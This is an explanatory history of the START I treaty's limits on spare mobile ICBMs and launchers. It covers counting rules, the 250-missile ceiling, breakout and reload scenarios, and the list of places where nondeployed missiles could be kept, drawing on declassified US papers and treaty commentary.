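# START I limits on nondeployed mobile ICBMs and where they could be stored

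## Why spare mobile missiles worried the negotiators

START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, committed the United States and the Soviet Union to cutting their long-range nuclear forces. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Moscow on July 31, 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later, before Bush had sent the treaty to the Senate, and the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992 made Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan parties to the treaty alongside Russia. The Senate approved the treaty on October 1, 1992, and it entered into force on December 5, 1994, according to the State Department's *Preface* to the published negotiating record. It expired in December 2009.

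The treaty covered three kinds of weapon: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 km; ballistic missiles on submarines; and heavy bombers. Each side had seven years to come down to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers with no more than 6,000 warheads, according to the text in the State Department's *START Treaty*. Smaller limits applied within the 6,000, including one of 1,100 warheads on mobile launchers, the road vehicles and railcars that carry and launch an ICBM. Both sides were far above the main limits in September 1990. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the US government's official commentary, lists 2,246 delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers) and 10,563 warheads for the United States, and 2,500 and 10,271 for the Soviet Union. Neither side was above the mobile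 limit when the treaty was signed.

These limits covered deployed missiles, meaning those that the treaty treats as being in or on a deployed launcher. A missile in a depot or at a repair plant is nondeployed. Here, "spare missile" means any nondeployed ICBM of a type made for mobile launchers, whether kept for replacement, testing or another purpose. Spare missiles did not count toward the 1,600 and 6,000 limits, and the negotiators eventually set a separate limit of 250 for each side.

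### Counting launchers

Satellites can photograph a closed silo but not the missile inside it. SALT II, the 1979 treaty that never entered into force, therefore limited launchers, and START I kept this method for deployed missiles. Each deployed launcher counted as holding one missile, even if it was empty. According to the commentary republished by the Federation of American Scientists, this rule was meant to stop either side from lowering its total by claiming that some of its launchers were empty. If a crew removed a missile but kept it at the same base, it still counted as the missile in that launcher, which avoided counting it twice.

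The method suits silos well because a silo cannot be moved, and refilling it takes heavy equipment and hours of work in the open. Satellites can also detect when a new silo begins to count. Under START I, that happened once the builders had finished digging and pouring concrete, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first.

A new mobile launcher, by contrast, came under the treaty when it first left its factory, and after that it could be almost anywhere within a large district. In *A note on mobile missiles*, Pavel Podvig (2021) translated an internal Soviet paper from about 1990. According to that paper, a division of road-mobile missiles had a patrol area of 40,000 to 50,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Denmark, and a division of missile trains had up to 10,000 km of track, with 350 to 370 stopping places. If a satellite photographs a launcher on Monday and a launcher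 200 km away on Thursday, the analyst may be looking at two launchers or at the same one twice.

The Soviet Union had two mobile ICBMs. The SS-24 carried ten warheads and was based either on trains, with three missiles to a train, or in silos. The SS-25, or Topol, carried one warhead and was based on a heavy truck. According to the paper that Podvig translated, the mobile force had 24 rail-based SS-24s and 243 SS-25s, with 483 warheads in total, less than half the later ceiling of 1,100.

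The United States had only plans for mobile ICBMs. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time that Bush proposed in 1989 to move 50 Peacekeeper (MX) missiles, with 500 warheads in total, from silos to trains and to revive the road-mobile Small ICBM, or "Midgetman". The Small ICBM would not have been ready before the middle or late 1990s.

### Reload and breakout

A stored missile is a threat only if it can be put on a launcher. Reload means putting another missile on a launcher after the first has been fired or removed, which gives a launcher that both sides have already counted a second shot. The launcher has to survive the opening exchange and be brought together with a spare missile. *Memorandum From Richard Davis of the National Security Council Staff* forwarded a June 1989 options paper, which adds that the transport and handling equipment has to survive too. A mobile launcher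 has an advantage here because it can drive away from where it fired. START I later banned rapid reload.

Breakout is a quick rise above a treaty's limits using equipment held in reserve or in secret. Here, it means putting a stored missile on an uncounted launcher. The options paper names mobile launchers kept hidden until a crisis and "soft" launchers, which are makeshift stands above ground with no protection against attack. A government could use breakout to change the balance before any war had started, then threaten or strike from the stronger position.

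A hypothetical case shows the difference. Suppose one side has 100 declared mobile launchers, each with a ten-warhead missile, and 50 spare missiles in storage. Its 1,000 warheads on mobile launchers are within the limit of 1,100. If 30 launchers survive the first exchange of a war and reach the depots, they can reload with 30 of the spare missiles, which carry 300 warheads. The other 20 spares have no launcher. But if the same side also has 50 hidden launchers, it can deploy 150 missiles with 1,500 warheads before a war begins, 400 over the limit. With single-warhead missiles, the 50 hidden launchers would add only 50 warheads. Many US officials drew the same distinction and wanted to ban the ten-warhead SS-24 while permitting the single-warhead SS-25.

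How much a hidden reserve matters also depends on the size of the declared forces. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Brent Scowcroft sent Bush a staff paper in June 1989 that gave a deliberately simple example. 500 secret extra weapons would probably make no military difference if each side had 10,000, but they could matter a great deal if each side had 1,000. Deep cuts in deployed missiles therefore make the contents of the depots more important.

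Deep cuts can also increase the number of missiles in storage, because a limit on launchers requires a state to destroy silos but not the missiles removed from them. Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, made this point in papers attached to *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*. His department estimated that without limits on nondeployed missiles, the START reductions would themselves add about 650 large multiple-warhead missiles to the Soviet reserve. Part of that total would be SS-18s, the heaviest ICBM in service. The Soviet Union had agreed to halve its force of 308, and the 154 missiles removed from their silos could carry 1,540 warheads.

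### The Soviet case for mobility

Soviet planners valued mobile missiles because an attacker could not be sure of finding them. The paper that Podvig translated describes them as weapons for retaliating after the country had absorbed an attack. In that situation, they were to carry out 90 percent of the Rocket Forces' tasks. Silo missiles would take the main role only if the Soviet Union launched while the attack was still under way.

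The margin was smaller than those percentages suggest. Normally about 20 percent of the regiments were on patrol or at field positions, and the rest were in shelters at known bases. The planners expected mobile missiles to hit up to 80 targets in the United States after a surprise attack, against a stated goal of 200. Podvig thinks the figure of 80 assumes that one train and about 50 Topols would survive. That matches the total warhead count, since the train's three missiles carried ten warheads each and each Topol carried one.

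Because so few launchers were expected to survive an attack, any verification measure that revealed the position of those on patrol was a military threat. Scowcroft's staff told Bush that whatever makes mobile missiles easier to detect also makes them more vulnerable to attack, which weakens the reason for having them.

Washington also had a less cooperative interest in limiting mobile missiles. The decision papers of June 1989 list fewer "relocatable targets" among the benefits of a low ceiling on mobile warheads, meaning fewer Soviet missiles that US forces would have to find and hit. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history, treats this as part of a pattern in which the Reagan and Bush administrations adopted the language of strategic stability while changing its substance in ways that favored the United States. The June papers only partly support that reading, since they also record officials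 arguing that mobile missiles were stabilizing on both sides and that the United States should build its own.

The Soviet argument did not depend on spare missiles, though. Mobility protects a missile that is already on its launcher, but a spare in a depot at a known location does nothing to help the force survive a first strike. A cap on spare missiles and rules about where to keep them would weaken the Soviet force far less than close tracking of its patrols, which may be why Soviet negotiators offered such measures early.

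### What US intelligence could count

Concern about Soviet reserves was stronger than the evidence supported. Cheney's department wrote that the National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments of the US intelligence agencies, had "long recognized the existence and significance" of a Soviet ability to fire ICBMs a second time from the same launchers. But the department wanted the widest limits, and its summary of the estimates gave no figure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who would have had to plan against a second salvo, were not concerned about Soviet reloads. They doubted that stored missiles were of much military use to the Soviet Union, especially those for silos and submarines.

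The agencies were closer to agreement on counting. Davis reported that years of study had produced no accurate way to monitor inventories of nondeployed missiles, especially those that already existed. Even for deployed missiles, Scowcroft's staff described great uncertainty in the estimates of road-mobile missiles and more in those of rail-mobile ones. According to Cheney, both the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency judged the verification scheme then proposed inadequate for mobile missiles.

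Some of the record is still closed. The declassified version of Scowcroft's memorandum omits two and a half lines directly after the words "Verification is important" in its passage on nondeployed missiles, and the editors did not print a paper on Soviet requirements for such missiles that accompanied Davis's memorandum. The open papers establish that the United States could not count the Soviet reserve, but not that the reserve was large.

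Scowcroft's staff warned that verification could be the "Achilles heel" of ratification, because senators had said during the debate on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles that they would hold START to a stricter standard. The staff gave Bush two possible standards for verification. The first was to detect all cheating, and the second was to detect militarily important cheating in time to respond. They warned that the problem of mobile missiles might have no solution under the first standard. Cheney took the firmer view that a treaty allowing mobile missiles without effective verification could not be ratified.

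### From a ban to a ceiling

American attempts to limit stored missiles began in 1982, when Ronald Reagan decided that START should cover all nondeployed ballistic missiles. His administration regarded their absence from SALT II as one of that treaty's critical flaws. On November 1, 1985, the United States proposed banning mobile missiles altogether, according to a government chronology reposted by USINFO. It did so because limits on them would be difficult to verify. A ban helps a side that cannot count the other's missiles, because seeing a single mobile launcher anywhere proves a violation.

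The Soviet Union was already deploying both of its systems and would not give them up. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from a March 1988 meeting in Washington shows how far the two delegations' positions had moved. Paul Nitze said that the United States could reconsider the ban if the sides found effective verification, and he sketched a scheme in which launchers would stay inside restricted areas except for notified departures. Aleksei Obukhov offered a Soviet limit of 800 mobile launchers and said that his side could open the roofs of the launcher shelters, perhaps once a year at each base, so that the Americans could count the launchers. To rule out rapid reload, he also proposed limiting the number of nondeployed ICBMs at each missile base and putting storage sites a specified distance away. The Soviet side had therefore proposed two of the main ideas in the later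 rules on spare missiles, a numerical cap and physical separation, more than three years before the treaty was signed.

Meanwhile the United States was narrowing its proposal on nondeployed missiles, partly because of cost. It bought missiles at the most economical rate and stockpiled them for decades of testing and replacement, and estimates of its needs ran from several hundred to well over a thousand. A low limit would have slowed production and raised the price of each missile. Davis cited the Peacekeeper, whose unit cost rose from $16 million to $60 million when Congress stretched its production from 5 years to 14. In August 1988 Reagan exempted submarine missiles and older silo missiles, and kept numerical limits only for mobile ICBMs, heavy ICBMs and large "modern" ones that a state could make mobile in a breakout.

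Bush inherited this position along with the ban, then asked Congress to fund two American mobile missiles. Some advisers thought it absurd to request money for expensive weapons while proposing to outlaw them. Cheney wanted to keep the ban as leverage, since the Soviet Union would have little reason to accept strict verification once it was allowed to deploy. He also feared that Congress would refuse to fund the American programs and leave the Soviet Union with a monopoly. The Los Angeles Times piece *Mobile Missile Deal Is Shot Full of Holes* argued that no limit on mobile missiles could be verified, and that permitting them would make it much easier to cheat with stockpiled missiles. In June 1989 Bush kept the ban for the time being.

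Bush had six options on nondeployed missiles. Cheney's Defense Department wanted numerical limits on nearly every modern land-based type and on all future types. The State Department and the director of central intelligence preferred to limit mobile ICBMs and other ICBMs that travel fully fueled. The Joint Chiefs wanted no limits but, as a fallback, would accept them only for types that a side had deployed on mobile launchers. Scowcroft recommended Cheney's option until the government had worked out its own requirements, and Bush approved it.

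Neither decision lasted, and by March 1990 Bush was proposing to Gorbachev that START eliminate only mobile missiles with multiple warheads, which would allow the SS-25 and the Small ICBM. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Moscow to the Department of State* records that Richard Burt, the chief US negotiator, reminded his Soviet counterpart, Yuri Nazarkin, that the United States was willing to lift the ban only if the verification problems were solved. Both governments had already approved an agreement on rail launchers, but the negotiators were still divided over whether the Soviet Union would give notice of road launcher movements.

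The final treaty allowed both kinds of mobile missile. Its ceiling of 1,100 warheads fell between the 800 to 1,000 that US officials had considered proposing and the 1,600 that the Soviet side had asked for.

The outcome on stored missiles came closest to the Joint Chiefs' fallback. In the second half of 1990, Burt told Secretary of State James Baker in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation* that the emerging package would allow each side 250 nondeployed mobile ICBMs and would not require either side to destroy ICBMs or submarine missiles. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for such destruction and its attempt to leave the silo version of the SS-24 out of the count.

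The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acts to Cut Nuclear Arms* (1991) reported that on September 27, 1991, two months after signing the treaty, Bush announced that his administration would stop supporting a mobile ICBM. This left the Soviet Union as the only party with mobile launchers to reload.

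## Defining a spare missile and setting the ceilings

A ceiling of 250 missiles required both sides to agree on what counted as one missile, and the two countries stored their missiles differently. The United States stored and shipped its ICBMs as separate stages, each a section of the missile with its own engine. Soviet factories assembled each missile and shipped it sealed in a launch canister, from which a crew could later fire it.

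### What counts as one missile

Article III of the treaty, in the State Department's text, counts missiles differently depending on how they are stored. If a country keeps a type of missile in stages, the first stage counts as the missile. If it keeps the type assembled without a canister, the assembled missile counts. If it keeps the type assembled in a canister, the missile and canister count together as one. According to the official commentary republished by the Federation of American Scientists, all American types fell under the first-stage rule. All Soviet ICBMs came in canisters except the SS-13, which the Soviets kept in stages.

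Under the first-stage rule, surplus upper stages do not count as missiles. A depot with 60 first stages and 90 second stages is counted as holding 60 missiles, which is sensible because a second stage cannot be launched without a first stage.

The canister rule could have tempted an owner to store missiles differently to avoid the count. Read literally, it would not have counted SS-25s that the Soviet factory shipped without canisters. The negotiators closed this gap with the 28th of the treaty's 38 agreed statements, all of which are explained in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*. The statement allows a missile of a canister type to be outside its canister only at a few kinds of place, such as its factory, an elimination site or an exhibition. If one is found outside its canister anywhere else, every missile of that type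 is treated from then on as a missile kept in stages, unless the two sides agree otherwise, and each first stage counts as a missile whether or not it is in a canister.

The canister rule was a compromise. Soviet negotiators insisted throughout the talks that the canister was an inseparable part of the missile, and the American side wanted a rule it could verify. They agreed to count a canister as full from the time it first leaves a plant where workers load missiles into canisters until a crew launches the missile or workers remove it to destroy it.

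The treaty counts each canister as holding a missile, the same approach it uses for launchers, so nobody has to look inside. The owner cannot lower the total by claiming that a row of canisters beside a depot is empty, or by taking a missile out for repair. Canisters for different missile types must also look different, so an inspector can tell a closed canister for a ten-warhead SS-24 from one for a single-warhead SS-25.

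A canister no longer counts under this rule after a test launch, but it can still look like one that does. The treaty therefore required the Soviet side to destroy canisters used in test launches of mobile missiles. The United States, which had no mobile missile in a canister, kept the right to refurbish and reuse any canisters it might build for the Small ICBM.

A new missile starts to count toward the ceiling only when it first leaves its factory, even if it was finished earlier. This is one reason factory exits became so important to inspectors.

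### Training models in canisters

Canisters on static display, which are in effect museum pieces, and canisters that hold training models do not count as full, even though neither kind has fired its missile. The U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, the treaty's annex of definitions, defines a training model as a full-scale, inert copy of a missile that cannot be launched and that differs from a real missile in ways visible during inspection.

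Article IV allows each side to put no more than 20 canisters on static display after signature, but it does not limit the number of training models. The rules about where missiles may be kept do not apply to these models either. The Federation of American Scientists' commentary acknowledges that this creates a difficulty, because a satellite might photograph a canister at an undeclared site, and satellite images cannot show whether a canister holds a real missile or a model.

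This weakens the canister rule. One sighting of a real missile outside the permitted places ought to prove a violation, but the owner of a canister seen there can offer a lawful explanation. The other side could take the matter to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the treaty's standing body for disputes, where the owner would be "expected to make efforts" to show that the canister held no missile. Those efforts could include offering a visit, but the commentary mentions no deadline for the offer, and a crew that had been hiding a real missile could use the delay to replace it with a model.

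Once inside, inspectors should have been able to settle the question quickly from the visible differences, so the vulnerable period was between the photograph and the visit.

The scope for disguising real missiles as training models is also limited. If the Soviet Union had held 250 declared spares and passed off 20 more SS-24s as training models, it would have exceeded the ceiling by 8 percent and gained missiles able to carry 200 warheads. It would still have needed launchers for them, and the treaty is stricter about launchers. A nondeployed launcher carrying a training model may not leave its training facility, so the Soviet Union could not have used this excuse for a missile on such a launcher outside the facility, though it could have used it for a canister in storage.

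### When a missile becomes a spare

The annex defines a nondeployed ICBM as one "not contained, and not considered to be contained," in a deployed launcher. Under the second condition, a missile that a crew removes from its launcher but leaves at the same base does not become a spare.

Once a missile leaves the base, however, it counts as a spare, while its empty launcher still counts as loaded. According to Podvig (2021), a full division of road-mobile missiles had 36. If such a division sent three to a repair plant and had no replacements, a strict count would show 36 deployed missiles and 3 spares, a total of 39, when only 36 existed. This error disadvantages the owner by making its force look bigger than it is, and it cannot hide anything.

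The parties may have applied this rule less strictly in their reported data. *Last START data exchange* (2009), a post on a website about Russian nuclear forces, discusses a July 2009 entry that gave a count of 49, apparently for Russia's silo-based SS-27s. The post attributes the dip below 50 to a missile that was out of its silo on the reporting date. A reader's comment traced one SS-27 from the Tatishchevo base to the Votkinsk missile plant, where it was listed as nondeployed. If the silo was still a deployed launcher, it should have counted as loaded. Either Russia had reported the silo under another heading or the parties were applying the rule more loosely than its wording suggests.

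The annex does not count mobile test launchers as deployed, nor mobile launchers at sites that use ICBMs to send objects into space. A missile on one of these launchers therefore counts as nondeployed, or spare, even if it is fueled, upright and minutes from launch.

### Which missiles are mobile

The 250 ceiling covers "ICBMs for mobile launchers of ICBMs," which the annex defines by type. If a single missile of a type has ever been on a mobile launcher or flown from one, every missile of that type counts. A type also counts if a government declares it mobile. When Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty, the category included three types, the Soviet SS-24 and SS-25 and the American Peacekeeper.

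The Peacekeeper had never been tested or deployed on a mobile launcher. All those in service were in silos, so their warheads did not count toward the limit of 1,100 on mobile launchers, but the limit of 250 nondeployed missiles covered the spares. That limit still applied after Bush gave up on a mobile ICBM and the United States no longer intended to make the Peacekeeper mobile. Article V lets a new type leave the mobile category if no missile of that type has ever been on a mobile launcher or flown from one, but it does not allow this for types that already existed.

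The Soviet Union had a larger stake in this rule because it kept SS-24s in silos as well as on trains. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1997) lists the warheads declared in September 1990, including 560 on SS-24s in silos and 330 on SS-24s on trains. At ten warheads each, that makes 56 missiles in silos and 33 on trains. Most of these missiles were therefore in silos, but any of those 56 would become a mobile spare once it left its silo and its base.

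Counting by type avoided a dispute that neither side could settle. If the Soviet Union could have divided its stored SS-24s into silo spares and rail spares, the United States would have had to judge which kind of launcher a missile in a closed tube was meant for.

The rule can also apply to missile types that have only been based in silos. Suppose a side has 300 stored missiles of such a type, with no overall ceiling on them. If it test-fires one from a truck, all 300 immediately count as spare mobile missiles, and the side is at least 50 over the limit.

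### The numbers

Article IV limits each side to 250 spare missiles, including no more than 125 for rail launchers. The annex does not separately define a missile "for rail-mobile launchers", but on the Soviet side this can only mean the SS-24. Each side may also have no more than 110 nondeployed mobile launchers, including no more than 18 for rail. With three launchers to a train, 18 is enough for six trains.

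Smaller limits applied at particular kinds of site. Test ranges could hold 35 missiles for the treaty's first seven years and 25 after that, counting ICBMs and submarine missiles together. A nondeployed mobile ICBM at a range therefore counted toward both the range limit and the 250 ceiling. Test launchers were limited to 45, falling to 40, of which 20 could be mobile. Training facilities could have 40 nondeployed mobile launchers, holding only training models, with no more than 12 at Plesetsk, where the training facility was close to a test range. The mobile test launchers and the training launchers counted toward the 110 ceiling, so a side that filled both allowances would have 50 nondeployed launchers left for its bases, depots, repair plants and everything else. A missile base could have no more than two spares of each type.

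According to the Federation of American Scientists' commentary, these limits were meant either to prevent rapid reload or to stop a side from enlarging its force with equipment outside the main totals. The test range limit served the second purpose, because a government could add missiles meant for testing to its force.

The commentary also describes the 250 limit as the "only provision in the Treaty which actually requires destruction of any ballistic missile." Although the treaty was meant to cut two arsenals by about a third, it counts launchers, so a side that gives up a silo or a submarine tube may keep the missile.

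A side can run out of room for spare mobile missiles. If it has 240 spares and scraps 30 mobile launchers without keeping any of their missiles in service, it can add only ten of those missiles before reaching the ceiling of 250. It must then destroy 20 missiles or use them up in test flights, which also removes them from the count.

### Why silo and submarine spares had no overall ceiling

Part of the reason was American self-interest, since the United States wanted to keep its own large stocks of these missiles.

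Another, better argument is that stored silo missiles have no spare launchers to go into. Every ICBM silo counts as a deployed launcher unless it is used for testing, training or space launches, and satellites can spot a new silo. Article V permits ICBM launchers only in silos, on roads and on rails, except for simple above-ground stands at test ranges and space launch sites. A similar argument applies to submarine missiles. A submarine's launch tubes begin to count when it first enters the water, and Article V bans loading a submarine missile on a mobile ICBM launcher or converting it for use on one.

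The negotiators handled the remaining issue, reloading, base by base. They limited both the spare missiles at each silo base and the equipment for lowering them into silos, because a crew needs both to reload. They offered two combinations of missiles and equipment so that the Soviet Union could continue its existing practice.

The argument is persuasive for silos, but it depends on nobody secretly building makeshift launch stands, a risk the American options paper of June 1989 had identified. START I banned such stands outside the permitted sites but set no ceiling on stored missiles of the silo-based types. A side could therefore legally store hundreds of large missiles, including the SS-18s from the silos it had to destroy, and no other limit applied to them if the ban on stands failed. The treaty did set a ceiling for mobile types, which suggests that the negotiators had much more confidence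 in satellites' ability to find a new silo or launch stand than a new truck-mounted launcher.

### The exemption for retired missiles

The 37th Agreed Statement exempts some mobile missiles from the ceiling of 250. A "retired type" is one that was deployed when the treaty came into force but has since lost all its launchers, except those used for testing or space launches. If a retired mobile type has only ever had one warhead, its missiles do not count toward the ceiling, nor are they subject to the rules on how to destroy missiles. Among the missiles then in service, only the SS-25 could qualify.

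Neither the statement nor the official commentary on it gives a reason for the exemption, but the missile counts suggest one. The Soviet Union declared 288 SS-25s on launchers in September 1990. If it had later scrapped all 288 launchers, those missiles alone would have exceeded the ceiling by 38. Without an exemption, it would have had to destroy the excess missiles too. The United States had little to fear from letting the Soviet Union keep them, since a retired SS-25 has one warhead, no deployed launcher and, under Article V, no production line.

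The same reasoning does not hold for the SS-24. The 89 SS-24s in Soviet service in 1990 could carry 890 warheads, about three times as many as the 288 SS-25s. Retired missiles of multiple-warhead types therefore remained subject to the ceiling, and the Peacekeeper would have too.

Under the exemption, retired single-warhead missiles still had to stay in permitted places, which did not include missile bases. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the agreed statements, the two sides would no longer include the numbers of a retired type in their data exchanges. The United States would therefore know where old SS-25s could be kept, but not how many to expect there.

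None of this was tested. A single deployed launcher keeps a type from being retired, and the reader's comment in *Last START data exchange* mentions SS-25 launchers still deployed at the Teykovo base in July 2009, five months before the treaty expired. Every spare SS-25 therefore seems to have stayed under the ceiling for the life of the treaty.

### What the two sides declared

The two governments exchanged their figures in the Memorandum of Understanding, the part of the treaty that lists numbers, types and sites. The first set was correct as of September 1, 1990. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, one section gives the totals for all the limits outside the main ones, and only one of those totals exceeded its limit. The Soviet Union had 37 fixed test launchers where the treaty allowed 25, so it had to destroy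 12 before the treaty took effect.

Neither side therefore had more than 250 spare missiles or 110 nondeployed mobile launchers, and both were within the rail limits. The commentary does not give the totals, so readers cannot tell from it whether the Soviet Union had, for example, 60 or 240 spares in 1990.

Later figures for spares are scarce as well. Every six months the State Department published a fact sheet based on the newest data. One of them, reprinted in DefenceTalk's *Updated numbers published showing strategic arms reductions*, lists only "the more significant aggregate data," according to its note. In practice this meant deployed missiles, their warheads and their throw-weight, the load a missile can lift. The full data exchanges listed individual missiles at individual sites. The comment on the July 2009 data lists three nondeployed SS-27s, the one at Votkinsk and two at a storage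 facility at Khrizolitovyy. The SS-27 also had a road-mobile version, so if the parties treated both versions as one type, all three counted toward the 250. They cannot have been Russia's whole reserve, because the list leaves out the SS-25 and any SS-24s still in storage.

The declared totals also had a weaker status than the warhead numbers. The two sides formally agreed how many warheads to attribute to each type, but each side declared the size of its own stock, and the other kept the right to dispute that figure.

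On this evidence, the ceiling did not initially force either country to destroy missiles, and it was generous relative to the forces it covered. In September 1990 the Soviet Union had 377 missiles of mobile types in service, counting the SS-24s in silos, so a full reserve would have given it two spares for every three deployed missiles. The limit of 125 for the SS-24 alone was higher than the number in service. The United States had 50 Peacekeepers in service and was allowed five times that many in reserve.

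A generous ceiling can still force a side to destroy missiles later, when it takes launchers out of service and puts their missiles into storage. This was most likely to happen with the SS-24. If the Soviet Union had begun with more than 36 of them in reserve and then withdrawn all 89 deployed missiles from service, it would have passed the ceiling of 125 and had to destroy the excess. SS-25 deployments, by contrast, were growing. The Arms Control Association's figures show 360 deployed in January 1997, 72 more than in 1990. For most of the 1990s, the ceiling probably limited the growth of reserves but did little to shrink existing ones.

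### How many warheads a full reserve could carry

Since the declared stocks are missing, the ceilings have to serve as an upper bound. The warhead numbers are ten for the SS-24 and one for the SS-25. They are firm because the two governments had agreed on almost all such numbers at the Washington summit of December 1987, and Article V forbids either side to raise them later. The table assumes that the Soviet Union filled every allowance, with as many SS-24s as the rail limit permitted.

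| Type | Spare missiles allowed | Warheads per missile | Warheads on all spares | Nondeployed launchers allowed | Warheads on those launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-24 (rail) | 125 | 10 | 1,250 | 18 | 180 |
| SS-25 (road) | 125 | 1 | 125 | 92 | 92 |
| Total | 250 | | 1,375 | 110 | 272 |

The total of 1,375 is more than the 1,100 warheads that the treaty allowed on all deployed mobile launchers, so a legal reserve could in principle have carried more warheads than the force it supported. The figure overstates the mobile reserve somewhat, because some of the SS-24s would have been spares for silos. It also assumes that 1,375 actual warheads were in storage, but START I counted warheads only on deployed missiles and bombers. The total could also have been higher, since Article V does not rule out a new road-mobile missile with up to ten warheads. A reserve of 250 such missiles would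 have carried 2,500 warheads, though neither side had a missile of this kind.

The small number of launchers greatly reduces the threat. The 110 nondeployed launchers could have carried 18 SS-24s and 92 SS-25s, with 272 warheads, about a fifth of the 1,375 on all 250 spare missiles. The remaining 107 SS-24s and 33 SS-25s could not have been fired until a launcher became available. Even using 272 warheads would have required the Soviet Union to empty its test ranges and training facilities of mobile launchers without satellites detecting it.

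The size of a breakout with declared equipment therefore depended almost entirely on the launcher ceiling. Cutting the allowance of spare SS-24s from 125 to 50 would still have left 272 warheads. Cutting the rail launchers from 18 to 12, while keeping the total number of launchers at 110, would have reduced that to 218.

Reloading is less clear-cut, because the deployed launchers would also be available. The Soviet Union had 33 deployed rail launchers and 288 road launchers in September 1990. If every one had fired, survived and reached the spare missiles, the rail launchers could have taken 33 SS-24s, but there would have been only 125 SS-25s for the road launchers. The missile ceiling therefore has some effect here, limiting the second salvo to 455 warheads instead of the 618 possible with a spare missile for every launcher. But on Podvig's reading of the Soviet planners' figures, only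 one train and about 50 road launchers would have survived a surprise attack. Reloading them all would have taken three SS-24s and about 50 SS-25s, or about a fifth of the permitted reserve.

The missile ceiling, unlike the launcher ceiling, could limit the use of undeclared launchers. Each hidden rail launcher armed with an SS-24 would have added ten warheads until the spare missiles ran out. But the ceiling of 125 spare missiles was high enough that the Soviet Union could have loaded its 18 declared spare launchers and still armed 107 secret ones, more than three times the number of rail launchers it had in service.

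## Listing the places where spare missiles may be kept

The ceiling of 250 would have been very hard to check if each side could have stored its spare missiles anywhere, so paragraph 9 of Article IV lists the kinds of place where a nondeployed missile may be. A spare mobile missile anywhere else is a violation, even if the total is within the ceiling. According to the official commentary republished by the Federation of American Scientists, these location rules are meant to strengthen verification by limiting where the weapons could be.

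### The two lists

The missile list in the State Department's text names ten kinds of facility. Two of them, submarine bases and the shore sites where crews load submarines, apply only to submarine missiles. The other eight can hold spare mobile missiles. A separate list names nine kinds of facility for nondeployed mobile launchers, and only four kinds appear on both lists.

| Kind of place | Spare mobile missiles | Nondeployed mobile launchers |
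|---|---|---|
| Maintenance facility of a mobile missile base | Yes | Yes |
| Loading facility | Yes | Yes |
| Test range | Yes | Yes |
| Space launch facility | Yes | Yes |
| Factory, repair plant, depot or elimination site for missiles | Yes | No |
| Factory, repair plant, depot or elimination site for launchers | No | Yes |
| Training facility | No | Yes |

The annex of definitions, published by the U.S. State Department, defines a maintenance facility as the part of a missile base where crews service missiles and launchers. It defines a loading facility as a site outside the bases and test ranges where crews put mobile missiles on their launchers or take them off. Depots and repair plants had to be outside the bases and on the treaty's list of sites, so a government could not make a warehouse lawful after the fact by calling it a depot. Article IV capped storage and repair sites at 50,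 so a government also could not declare every warehouse in the country.

Crews could move a spare silo missile around its base because it had to get from the maintenance facility to the silo. On a mobile missile base, a spare could be outside the maintenance facility only if the crew had just taken it off a launcher at that base, and the base then had to have a matching empty launcher.

Missiles and launchers could also be in transit, which the annex defines as a one-way movement between two facilities or locations. Paragraph 12 of Article IV limits each transit to 30 days. Without that limit, the list of permitted places would have been ineffective, because an owner could have left a missile on a railway siding for years and described it as in transit. The article does not limit how many missiles may be in transit at once or how soon a missile may set out again, so an owner could in principle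 have kept some of its reserve on the move. But it had to notify the other side of transits, and constant travel by the same missiles would have looked odd.

Test launchers had to stay at test ranges, except that a rail-mobile test launcher could leave its range for up to 30 days if it returned to the same range without visiting another facility. Each side could move up to six launchers this way each calendar year, with no more than one train of three launchers out at a time. These narrow terms matter because every exception gives one side a lawful explanation for equipment that the other has photographed in open country.

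### Where a site ends

Applying a rule about being inside a site requires agreement on the site's boundary, which the two sides drew on diagrams. The US State Department's *Supplemental Documents* (2002) records that the diagram of Bershet', a Russian base for missile trains, omitted some rail spurs north of the entrance that were connected to the main line. The United States dropped its questions on the understanding that Russia would not use the spurs to base, store or maintain the equipment declared for the base.

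The parties could also change a facility's boundaries through the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC). In May 1996 they agreed on a new boundary for the maintenance facility at Teykovo, a base for road-mobile missiles, according to the first statement in the US State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements ("S" Series)* (2002).

According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the commentary, the 1991 agreement on exchanging site diagrams and coordinates is classified, so outsiders could not check a sighting near a fence for themselves.

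### Why prototypes stayed away from bases

Prototypes, which are missiles under development, could be kept at factories, depots and test ranges but not at submarine bases or the maintenance facilities of missile bases. Under the annex, missiles of a new type are prototypes if no warheads have yet been attributed to the type, their owner has flight-tested no more than 20 of them, and none of their launchers is deployed. The American Small ICBM was a prototype when Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty.

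According to the commentary, the ban on prototypes at operational bases prevents suspicion of covert deployment. A deployed missile's attributed warheads count toward the 6,000 total, but a prototype has no attributed warheads. If the Soviet Union had kept ten prototypes at an operational base, with trained crews and support vehicles nearby, the United States would have had to judge whether they were there for trials or already in service but uncounted, and satellite images are poor evidence of intentions. Under the ban, the United States would only have needed to establish that a prototype was at the base to identify a violation. Launchers for prototype missiles were banned from the maintenance facilities of mobile bases for the same reason.

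The rule was a small burden on the owner because development work belongs at factories and test ranges anyway, and crews at a base could prepare for a new missile with training models, which the location rules do not cover.

### Rocket motors

Restricting where finished missiles may be kept can reveal a violation only after the missile has been built. Paragraph 10 of Article IV therefore also lists the permitted places for a component, the solid rocket motor of a mobile missile's first stage. The annex defines this motor as the case filled with solid fuel. Such motors could be only at places where they were made and stored, places where they were tested, and factories for mobile missiles.

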